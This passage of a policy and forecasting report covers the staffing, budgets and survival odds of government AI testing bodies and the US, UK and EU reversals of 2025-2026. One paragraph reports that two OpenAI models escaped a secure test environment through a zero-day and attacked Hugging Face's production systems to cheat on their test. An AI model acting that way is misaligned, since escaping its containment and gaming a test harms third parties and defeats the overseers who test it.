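### Institutes elsewhere and the American states

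The New York Times names Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries that have formed institutes similar to the British one, but it does not give their size. South Korea founded one in 2024. Australia's opened in 2026, a year after UK AISI's chief technology officer travelled there to meet government leaders. The table leaves out all of these institutes because listing them by name alone would suggest that we know more about them than we do.

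Opening an institute is weak evidence of capacity. The World Internet Conference found that most countries were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation, so several may have an institute before they have a team that can test a new model.

Any figures that become available for these institutes could be misread in the same ways. Suppose a government announces $50 million over five years for an institute hosted by a university. The institute would get $10 million a year, the same as the US centre's budget, not five times as much. If 30 professors each give it one day a week, it has 30 affiliated researchers but only six full-time equivalents. If it spends half its money on grants for research into the social effects of AI, at most $5 million a year goes to oversight of frontier AI.

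Two American states have also given public bodies work on frontier AI. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to receive reports of critical safety incidents from developers. New York's law, signed that December, led to plans for an office within the Department of Financial Services. Both parent agencies have large duties outside AI, from wildfires in California to banks and insurers in New York, so their total staff numbers don't measure their capacity to oversee AI. Forecasters should instead count the posts that each state's budget assigns to its frontier AI law. Until such posts exist, they should record a new duty with no known staff.

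State offices still need to be counted separately. An official who receives incident reports learns what a developer chooses or is required to disclose. These reports are useful, and in an emergency they may be the government's first warning. But they do not replace testing, so ten such officials would not be equivalent to ten people at UK AISI.

### Intelligence and defence bodies

Some of the government employees best able to examine frontier AI probably work for organisations that do not publish staff lists. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, opened an AI Security Center in 2023. Its British counterpart is GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, the public-facing body that advises companies on network defence. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories design nuclear weapons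 and run some of the world's largest computers, so they employ people who can recognise when an AI model gives a dangerous answer about weapons, and they have the computers to test for such answers.

The public can see that these organisations exist, roughly what they are for, and what advice they publish. Both governments also publish a total for their main intelligence spending, but the British total covers three agencies and the American one covers many more. Neither total separates out spending on AI, let alone on testing frontier models, so the totals are useful for little more than ruling out absurd estimates.

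The rest has to be inferred from indirect signs, each of which misleads differently. Job advertisements show what skills an agency wants, but not whether it filled the post, and one advertisement may cover several vacancies. Published test reports name only people whose work is public. Contracts show an agency's spending on computing, but not what it uses the computing for. A laboratory may report thousands of AI researchers when nearly all of them use AI to study materials, fusion or the climate.

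The purpose of the work is a bigger problem than its secrecy. An intelligence agency may use AI to translate intercepted messages, defend its networks against attackers who use AI, and test what the latest models can do. Only the testing is clearly oversight capacity. The British government's October 2026 package, which is public, has the same mixture. It includes money for UK AISI and for AI tools that find weaknesses in the country's infrastructure. Adding up everything with "AI" and "security" in its title would give a large total, but most of it would be for work other than oversight.

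Open and secret bodies also overlap, most visibly in Britain. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, and some of the institute's staff came from the intelligence agencies. The institute works with those agencies on emerging threats and keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government bodies and companies. These close ties could mean either that GCHQ has a substantial team of its own that the institute's work supports, or that it relies on the institute because it lacks such a team.

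An invented example shows how much this uncertainty can matter. Suppose the US centre has 17 to 40 staff, and the NSA and the national laboratories have 10 to 300 people who spend most of their time testing frontier models. The American total is then between 27 and 340. Nearly all of that range comes from the secret staffing at the NSA and the laboratories, so learning the US centre's exact headcount would hardly narrow it.

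For that reason, the five forecasting questions mostly concern bodies with public budgets or staff. Secret capacity still affects how to read the answers. If the US government moved ten testers from the Commerce Department to an intelligence agency, the public count would fall by a quarter or more, but the same number of people would be doing the work. Congress and outside researchers would find it harder to see the testers' findings, which is a real loss of openness, but the government would keep their skills. A public body might also grow by borrowing staff from a secret one, with no net gain to the government.

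The uncertainty is limited because these agencies hire from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else. A hidden team of a hundred frontier AI testers might leave no trace, but a team of several thousand would show up in the labour market, in computing contracts and in developers' dealings with government. A forecaster could therefore reasonably believe that American capacity is several times what one would estimate from the US centre's budget, but not a hundred times.

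### Set against the developers

The natural comparison for these bodies is the safety teams at the companies whose models they examine. The New York Times notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams working on safety controls, but it does not give their size. A company's count of safety staff may include people who moderate user content, protect its own network or write policy papers. Other employees work on both a model's safety and its usefulness. A ratio of government testers to company "safety staff" would compare two groups with different jobs, and a precise figure would hide that difference.

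Comparing UK AISI's £60 million with total corporate spending is more dramatic but less useful, because what companies spend on chips and data centres does not determine how much testing is needed. Computer Weekly reported that the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon, questioning the British government's technology spending in July 2026, put the leading global companies' spending at about £500 billion for the year. The £60 million is about 1/8,000 of that.

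Slower growth is more worrying than a small share. Wallich, who now runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, told GovInsider that safety staffing and investment at public institutions are growing more slowly than private AI research and development. Britain's plan for four years of flat funding supported that view, at least until the October announcement.

A better benchmark for size is METR, a private organisation with 30 staff that tests whether frontier models can carry out dangerous tasks on their own. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that if one narrow part of the field takes that many people, the AI Office will struggle to cover the whole field. They compare METR with the office's 125 staff, but the safety unit has only 36 to 40, which makes their argument stronger. That unit has to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as well as autonomy,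 and build legal cases.

UK AISI has at least 100 technical staff, is more than three times as large as METR, and covers more subjects. The US centre is probably about METR's size or smaller, but it has a much broader remit.

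## Setting a starting estimate from how public budgets change

Britain's testing body has £60 million a year and its American counterpart has $10 million. The best way to forecast those budgets for 2028 is to start with a base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, and then consider what is special about AI. The order matters because a summer of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems and an October announcement of £120 million make growth feel almost certain. Someone who starts from that feeling will probably adjust too little for how rarely public budgets double.

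A base rate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster counts. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman examined 421 US agencies and found that only 27 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that Kaufman's sample left out every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it consisted largely of survivors. Lewis instead took all the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of 426 had ended by the close of that period. Kaufman's count gives a death rate of 6 per cent and Lewis's gives 59 per cent. (Lewis's article prints 62 per cent, but Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure.)

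### Long calms and sudden jumps

The best-known account of how public budgets change is punctuated equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the early 1990s. In this theory, policy changes very little in most years and a great deal in a few. In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) trace this pattern to limited attention. Governments receive far more warnings and requests than they can consider, so they neglect most subjects most of the time, and problems build up. When a problem finally gets attention, the government has years of inaction to make up for and may overshoot.

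*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) tested the theory on budgets from several Western democracies and found the same pattern in presidential and parliamentary systems and at every level of government, although local budgets jumped less. In most systems, increases were more likely than cuts to be extreme. *Are All Budgets Punctuated?* (2006), a data memo written for Baumgartner and Jones, describes 12 sets of budgets from seven countries. Each observation is the percentage change in one spending category from one year to the next. The figures for US federal budget authority and British government spending are as follows.

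| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Number of yearly changes | 3,109 | 266 |
| Median change | +3.2% | +1.5% |
| Mean change | +11.3% | +1.7% |
| Width of the middle half | 16.4 points | 8.4 points |
| Largest cut | −100% | −40% |
| Largest rise | +972% | +48% |

Statisticians call this shape leptokurtic. Compared with a normal distribution, it has more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and far more very large ones. The US data have a standard deviation of 60.5 points. In a normal distribution with that spread, the middle half of the changes would span about 82 points, five times the actual range. The largest of 3,109 changes would be a rise of about 220 per cent, but the five largest in the data all exceeded 680 per cent. The memo also left out rises of more than tenfold, so the true extremes may be larger.

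The British data are closer to a normal distribution than the US data, but still far from it. L-kurtosis, which measures how peaked and fat-tailed a distribution is, is 0.123 for a normal distribution, 0.319 for British spending and 0.512 for US budget authority.

The 2009 article also fitted the changes to a power function, in which doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same number. If that number were four, a 200 per cent rise would be a quarter as common as a 100 per cent rise, and a 400 per cent rise would be a sixteenth as common. In a normal distribution, by contrast, changes beyond four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than changes beyond two. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) later warned that the usual graphs for spotting a power function can be misleading. Forecasters don't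 need the exact formula, because the memo's tests rejected a normal distribution for all 12 sets, which is enough to rule out treating a tripled budget as practically impossible.

### Why a straight trend line misleads

Suppose a budget rises 2 per cent a year for nine years and doubles in the tenth. It ends at 2.39 times its starting level, an average growth rate of 9.1 per cent a year. A forecast of 9.1 per cent for every year would be about 7 percentage points too high in each of the first nine years and 91 points too low in the tenth. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first nine years would have predicted 2 per cent growth in the tenth.

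Averaging yearly percentage changes also overstates growth when budgets rise and then fall back. A budget that doubles and then halves is back where it started, but its average change is +25 per cent a year. Such reversals are common. Segal and Baumgartner cite work by Flink and Robinson on more than 1,000 Texas school districts, where many of the large jumps were reversed the following year. This is one reason to start from the US median of 3.2 per cent rather than the mean of 11.3 per cent. Over five years, a budget would grow by 17 per cent at the median rate and 71 per cent at the mean rate.

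Trends also deserve some weight. Segal and Baumgartner sorted 3,699 yearly changes in US federal spending, from 1947 to 2014, into runs of growth or decline, ignoring single-year reversals that were offset the following year. Almost 65 per cent of the changes belonged to runs of four years or more. By their counts, 40 per cent of the runs of growth lasted that long, compared with 22 per cent of the runs of decline, so a body whose budget has started growing has a fair chance of further growth. But the long runs were no smoother than the short ones, with an L-kurtosis of 0.584 against 0.574. The budgets that grew most combined steady growth with one or more huge jumps.

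### Bodies too small for the data

None of the AI testing bodies would appear in Segal and Baumgartner's data, which exclude changes to budgets that started below $100 million in 2009 dollars. The British institute's budget is about $80 million in today's money, and the US centre's is a tenth of the cut-off.

Large spending categories are steadier partly because changes within them cancel out. If a department runs a hundred programmes of £10 million each, and a minister doubles one and closes another, the department's total stays the same even though each of those two budgets has changed by 100 per cent. A committee chair's preference can decide the US centre's budget, and the House proposal of up to $15 million for fiscal 2027 would be a 50 per cent rise. Britain's extra £120 million would also raise the institute's planned yearly budget by half if it all went to the institute in equal parts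 over the four years to 2029-30.

The historical figures are therefore a lower limit on how much such a budget might change. The question on UK AISI's spending requires real growth of about 41 per cent a year for two years. Only four of the 266 British changes in the memo (1.5 per cent) were that large. The institute's chance of one such year must be higher, because ministers can find £25 million much more easily than they can raise the whole defence or health budget by 41 per cent. Nobody can say how much higher, because the record of AI institutes is too short.

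### How long new agencies last

A reasonable starting estimate is that a government agency has about a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) tested the most common belief about agencies, that they last forever and that each year of survival makes the next one safer. They used the 398 US agencies left in Lewis's data after removing temporary ones, of which 227 had ended by 1997. Dividing those 227 endings by the agencies' combined lifetime of about 6,300 years gives a risk of 3.6 per cent a year, while the median lifetime they report, 12 years, would imply 5.6 per cent.

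An agency's risk of being closed changes with its age. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians who create an agency don't know whether it will bungle its work or defy them, and that closing it is costly and hard to undo, so they wait and see. The risk should then start low, rise as bad news arrives, and fall once the weak agencies have gone. In one of their models, which estimates each year of age separately, the odds of closure in the fifth year were about double those in the first. The timing of the peak is less certain, since that model puts it at two to five years, others put it later, and the article's conclusion gives 12. If the earlier estimates are right, the British, American and European bodies, all founded in 2023 or early 2024, will be at their highest risk of closure throughout the period to the end of 2028.

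Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure was 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in power when the agency was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The US centre started under President Biden, now answers to President Trump, and has no statutory basis. Raising the 5 per cent annual rate by two-thirds gives about 8 per cent a year, or roughly a 16 per cent chance of ending within two years, and the lack of a statute raises that chance further.

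*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015), a study of British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012, found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Meeting performance targets did not protect an agency. Having its own income helped somewhat, but UK AISI depends on money from its department. The institute has already survived one change of government, as Labour took over in 2024 and kept Sunak's institute under a new name.

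*Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) notes that, across many agencies, budget size has very little effect on survival, and argues that how large people believe an agency to be matters more. Even so, when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its science adviser, in 1995, it chose that office because it had a tiny budget, little political visibility and no constituency to defend it (Bimber, 1998, *The Death of an Agency*). The AI bodies are far better known than most offices with $10 million a year, which should help them survive.

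For all these numbers, Lewis excluded research institutions and offices too small for the official government manual, which would probably rule out the US centre. Lewis also did not count a change of name alone as an ending. An agency that kept some of its functions counted as ended only if its name, location and function all changed, so the centre's new name and brief in 2025 would not qualify. The base rate for closure therefore misses much of what can happen to oversight capacity, because a government can redirect an agency without closing it.

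### The case that AI will force governments to build capacity

Some of the best evidence for rapid budget growth comes from outside AI. In *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014) found that wars and economic collapses separated long periods of steady growth in US government spending between 1791 and 2010. States spend heavily on what they believe their security depends on, and a technology that can break into networks or help make biological weapons seems to qualify. The US space programme is an encouraging precedent for growth driven by rivalry with another power. By Segal and Baumgartner's figures, spending on space flight rose from $370 million in 1955 to $28.2 billion in 1965, in 2009 dollars.

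But a security threat does not protect every agency that works on it. Space spending fell by 66 per cent between 1966 and 1975. Lewis found that the risk of closure was about two and a half times higher in wartime, because presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilise. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which dealt with another catastrophic risk, lost its separate identity in 1999 when the State Department took over its functions, as Lewis (2004) notes in *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. The security argument supports growth in a government's total effort much better than growth in a particular civilian institute. Looking at where new money goes would help to distinguish the two. A larger testing budget at the Commerce Department would support the claim that security concerns expand civilian institutes, while new teams at the intelligence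 agencies would support only the weaker claim that they expand the total effort.

A second argument is that disasters create demand for regulators, which then learn how to do more. The US Food and Drug Administration is the classic example. In Daniel Carpenter's history, which Segal and Baumgartner summarise, the agency gained its modern powers in 1938, after a medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed people, and gained more in 1962, after thalidomide. Between the two crises, officials built up the organisation and worked out the scientific case for stricter rules, so they had a plan ready when the second one came.

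The reply, which comes partly from Carpenter's own earlier work with Lewis, is that visible failures also lead to agencies being abolished. After the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among US savings banks in the 1980s, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which had supervised those banks. Congress divided the Board's duties among other regulators, so the government continued the work. Whether an AI incident helps an overseer may depend on whether the public blames the developer or the government testers who had examined the model. The learning argument also has a timing problem, because the Food and Drug Administration had 24 years between its two expansions and the questions here allow about two.

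### The case that growth will stall

Industry can turn politicians against an agency that publishes unwelcome results. Lewis describes how the Bureau of Agricultural Economics annoyed members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and angered Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in Mississippi. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' lobby, consistently opposed the bureau. When Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and moved its functions elsewhere. A government institute could make similar enemies by reporting a serious danger in an American company's best-selling model.

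Industry can also keep an agency alive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four US agencies that Congress tried to eliminate. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment closed. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to the lively network of groups around it. AI developers that want government test results to show customers could form part of such a network. If a testing body publishes a critical report on a powerful domestic company and its next budget holds up, fear of industry influence on its funding was probably exaggerated.

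Fear of losing a technological race may also hold back oversight, because testing takes time and rules impose costs. The Trump administration has already given the US centre the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Rivalry can also increase public spending, as Segal and Baumgartner's space figures show for the enormous programme that grew out of competition with the Soviet Union. But that programme built rockets, and a government that sees AI in the same way might spend heavily on chips and data centres without increasing the budget for testing. Comparing the growth of the two budgets over several years would show whether this is happening.

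Relying on the companies' expertise is cheaper for governments than hiring their own experts. Trump's voluntary safety pact does this, and officials can always argue that a developer's engineers know a model better than any civil servant could. Sunak's objection to companies marking their own homework grows stronger each time government testers find something that the developer's announcement left out. If governments agree with him, they should spend more on independent checks as models become harder to test. Simply accepting more of the companies' own reports would mean that governments have accepted being dependent on the companies.

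The last argument is budget pressure. Carpenter and Lewis found fewer closures when deficits were high, even though almost everyone who wants to close an agency says that it will save money. They explain that closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay and for moving its duties elsewhere, and that governments short of cash avoid such costs. The result is somewhat uncertain because it weakened when they controlled for the number of new agencies created each year, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant.

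It also leaves out agencies that survive on less money. Carpenter and Lewis counted closures, and Britain's plans before October, a cut followed by a freeze, would not have caused one. If a government under fiscal pressure still raised real spending on AI testing in a year without a major incident, that would be good evidence against the pessimists. A rise just after an incident would be much weaker evidence, because both sides can explain it. The second and third budgets after the incident, when attention has moved on, would show whether the increase lasted.

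The case for growth seems stronger for governments' total spending on AI and security than for any one body's budget by 2028. None of the political scientists cited above was writing about AI, and AI oversight bodies are younger and smaller than most of those they studied. This is a reason to use a wide estimate centred only slightly above the historical median.

### A starting range for one year

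If a forecaster knows nothing else about an AI testing body, these are reasonable starting probabilities for the one-year change in its inflation-adjusted budget.

| Change in one year | Starting probability |
|---|---|
| The body closes or another absorbs it | 5% |
| Cut of more than 10% | 15% |
| Between −10% and +10% | 40% |
| Rise of 10% to 50% | 25% |
| Rise of 50% to 100% | 10% |
| Budget more than doubles | 5% |

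The median is growth of about 5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range from roughly −30 to +70 per cent. The 5 per cent chance of closure comes from the US survival data. The rest is a judgement based on the US budget figures. The middle half of the distribution is at least twice as wide as in the US data, because one decision can change a small body's whole budget. The mean, about 12 per cent, is close to the 11.3 per cent in those data.

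If each year's budget change were independent of the last, the table would imply about a one in seven chance that a budget at least doubles in two years. Growth that continues from year to year makes doubling somewhat more likely, while one-year windfalls that are reversed in the next budget make it less likely.

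## How policy reversals and incidents change the outlook

The UK AI Security Institute, the US centre and the EU AI Office all survived 2025 and 2026, but this is weak evidence that such agencies are durable. Even if each had a 5 per cent chance of closing each year, the three agencies, with about nine years of existence between them, would have had a 63 per cent chance of all lasting this long. The two years are better evidence of what governments do to such agencies short of closing them. In 2025 politicians in all three places backed away from the safety agenda of 2023, or at least from its vocabulary. In 2026 several of them partly reversed course because new models alarmed them.

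### The reversals of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Three days later, Trump ordered three of his advisers to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under Biden's order, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up at Biden's direction, stayed open, though the review could have ended it.

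In February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting, Vice President JD Vance argued that fretting about safety would not win the AI race. About 60 countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail and did too little to address national security. No testing body lost staff positions or funding because of the summit.

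On 11 February, during the summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. Judges would have applied these rules, not the AI Office, so the withdrawal didn't change the office's staff, money or duties. But the office lost a possible source of information, since lawsuits bring out internal documents that a regulator might not know to ask for.

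Three days later Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and added a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The team would work first on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Its funding was not cut when it was renamed, and the reduction planned for later years was part of a general spending review months afterwards.

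Press reports in February suggested that NIST would dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who have only a year or two in their posts and little job protection, but in early March it dismissed about 70. It is unclear how many of them worked on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, had already left. Cutting recent recruits is especially dangerous for a new body because they make up nearly all of its staff. According to Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025), agencies across the government quickly pushed out most of the AI experts hired under Biden, then looked for people with the same experience.

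In June the Commerce Department renamed the US institute and gave it a new brief. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The renamed centre nevertheless continued to test models and sign agreements with developers.

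The last reversal of the year was the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November. It became law in July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which national authorities mainly supervise, by 12 to 16 months. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still started on 2 August 2026 as planned. Its original proposal would also have given the AI Office more work by putting it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Forecasters would have been wrong to lower their estimates of the AI safety unit's capacity because of the package, although it could fairly be called a retreat from the AI Act.

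### The turn of 2026

The Trump administration's hands-off policy first ran into trouble over Anthropic. Early in 2026, talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use the company's models in classified settings. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In April, Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm because its hacking abilities were so strong that Anthropic gave it to only about 40 organisations. Zakrzewski, a Washington Post reporter, wrote that the new models' skill at finding software flaws led some officials to reconsider the hands-off approach that advisers with Silicon Valley ties had recommended.

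In June Trump signed an order that lets the government review powerful models before release if their developers agree. The government asked developers for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

For the US centre, the important part of the order is which agencies it puts in charge. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the lead on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency). They must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, among others, according to the copy kept by Astrid, an Italian policy foundation.

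The same month showed how much power the government had outside any testing body. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the restrictions before the end of June, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plans (Сизов, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, 2026). *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) attributed the ban largely to personality clashes. When Amazon had safety concerns about Anthropic, it took them to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Because the government can ban some of the country's best models and allow them again within a month, its actions are hard to forecast from a trend line.

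The US centre went through two directors. The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. Burns started on a Monday in April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials disliked his connection with Anthropic, and some senior figures had not known about the appointment in advance. Mitchell reported the Commerce Department's version, that Burns was still onboarding when the department decided to move in a different direction. The Post's account explains more, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, accepted it. Ball called the dismissal a "dumb but predictable own goal" and noted that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

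Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over as CAISI director and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. The department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, had called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the head of NIST was still filling in, ABC News reported.

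In the week that news of Fall's resignation came out, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models reached the internet through a zero-day, a software flaw that nobody had yet fixed, and then attacked Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test they were taking. Stan called it the first documented case of its kind. The danger arose during testing, which is a strong argument for competent testers.

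The governments responded in different ways. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August, using powers whose starting date legislators had fixed in 2024. Britain announced new money in October. In Washington Trump turned to the companies. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

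1. Controls inside the company that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

None of the layers requires a government tester, although the US centre could in principle be the external evaluator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, and its text leaves open whether to make it law later.

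Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent. Neither list includes anyone from the Commerce Department.

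The Super Intelligence Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its task, in Trump's words, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", and ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) also quotes a promise to protect Americans' interests. So far, its members are busy people with other jobs. Until it has its own budget and staff, a forecast should treat it as a change in who makes decisions, not as added capacity.

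### What survived, and why

A statute seems to protect rules better than it protects organisations. Trump could end Biden's order and the Commission could drop the liability proposal without legislators' consent, because no legislature had passed either. Changing the AI Act took eight months and required the consent of the European Parliament and the member states, and the changes left the rules for frontier models intact. But the Act does not set the size of the AI safety unit, and UK AISI, which has no statute, is several times larger. The US centre has no statute either, so something else must explain why it has fared worse than UK AISI.

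An oversight body does not need a security label to survive, since the EU AI Office has survived with a much more mixed brief. Security is still a popular explanation for survival, as both governments that renamed their institutes moved them towards national security, and both institutes still exist. In the United States, the label may even have hurt the centre. Once officials saw frontier models as a security problem, they turned to the agencies that already handle such problems, first in the June order and then in choosing an intelligence chief to lead the new task force. In July the White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department takes part, but the centre is not among the federal bodies named, according to Сизов, citing CNBC.

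When Britain became alarmed about security, UK AISI was an obvious place to put the work because it already had close ties to the intelligence agencies. The US centre was not in that position. This difference fits the weaker version of the security argument, that fear of AI expands a government's total effort but does not necessarily expand its civilian institute.

Technical reputation was of limited help. By August OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the US centre more money and support, according to ABC News, so at least one important developer valued it. But in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an independent industry standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Sizov remarks that the government had created the centre to do that job. The expertise behind a good reputation can also be a liability, because many of the people who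 know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Burns lost his job for having done so. Quality also doesn't explain the funding gap between the British and American bodies, since both were good enough to test Kimi K3 together.

Ministerial sponsorship fits the cases best. Kyle adopted Sunak's institute as part of Labour's own approach, and in July 2026 a minister announced that it would move closer to the prime minister. In Washington, the Commerce Department could not keep its choice for the centre's director for a week, and the centre had no comparable patron when it needed one. According to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, David Sacks had left his post as White House adviser on AI in March and become co-chair of the president's science and technology council. Trump has since commissioned a report on AI risks from that council. The comparison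 is harder for the EU, since the Commission as a whole proposed the AI Act and its current term runs until 2029.

This explanation is hard to use for forecasting because sponsors are easiest to recognise in hindsight. If Congress had given the centre $50 million this year, Lutnick would look like a powerful sponsor. A forecaster needs a sign visible beforehand, such as whether a minister puts political effort into supporting the body without being pressed to.

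The four explanations can each be present or absent, which makes 16 possible combinations, but there are only three bodies to compare. That is too few to separate the effect of a statute from that of a sponsor, especially since the EU body differs from the other two in almost every respect. The explanations can justify adjusting an existing estimate by several percentage points, but they are too weak to be the basis for one.

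### Whether a new name changes the work

Much of what changed in 2025 was wording, and the work itself may not have changed. Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. The record since then mostly supports them. The institute still tests models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which were always the main justification for its existence. The government's decision to drop bias was a real loss for people who worried about it, but it did not reduce the capacity to deal with catastrophic risk.

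"Super Intelligence" is even closer to a mere change of wording. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. Trump's September order told the executive branch to use the term as far as the law permits, but for now the term has the same legal definition as artificial intelligence, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The centre's third name therefore neither added nor removed duties. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft an updated definition for Congress, which could change which systems a future law covers.

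The American institute's renaming in June 2025 is harder to dismiss. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls it "more than cosmetic", and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes a shift from safety towards innovation. The new brief requires staff to resist foreign regulation, which leaves them less time to test models. Yet a year after the renaming, the agency examined Kimi K3's hacking skills, which is the kind of work the old institute was meant to do.

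Comparing a body's publications by subject in the years before and after it is renamed can show whether its work has changed. That is feasible for the British institute but no longer for the US centre, which has stopped publishing. A new name can also take effect late, when officials have to justify the next budget request in terms that fit the new name. A project on loss of control might be harder to defend at a centre for innovation than at a safety institute. A new name alone should therefore lower a forecast only slightly, but one accompanied by departures or a smaller budget should lower it a good deal.

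### A rough yearly chance of reversal

Three bodies over the three calendar years from 2024 to 2026 make nine body-years. The table shows which of them included a reversal.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | New name, narrower remit | None |
| US centre | None | Biden order revoked, staff losses, new name and brief | Director forced out, third name |
| EU AI Office | None | None | High-risk rules postponed |

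The Digital Omnibus is in the 2026 column because it became law that year. The liability proposal is missing because the AI Office would not have applied it.

Four of the nine body-years (44 per cent) had a reversal if every cut, renaming, redirection or withdrawal of rules counts. If a reversal counts only when it caused a body to lose people or duties connected with frontier AI, or more than a tenth of its budget, only the two American years qualify (22 per cent). That falls to one (11 per cent) if losing a director is considered ordinary turnover.

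Rates from tiny samples are often too extreme. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with a reversal and one without, which gives (2 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 27 per cent. If the years were independent and every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 9 and 51 per cent.

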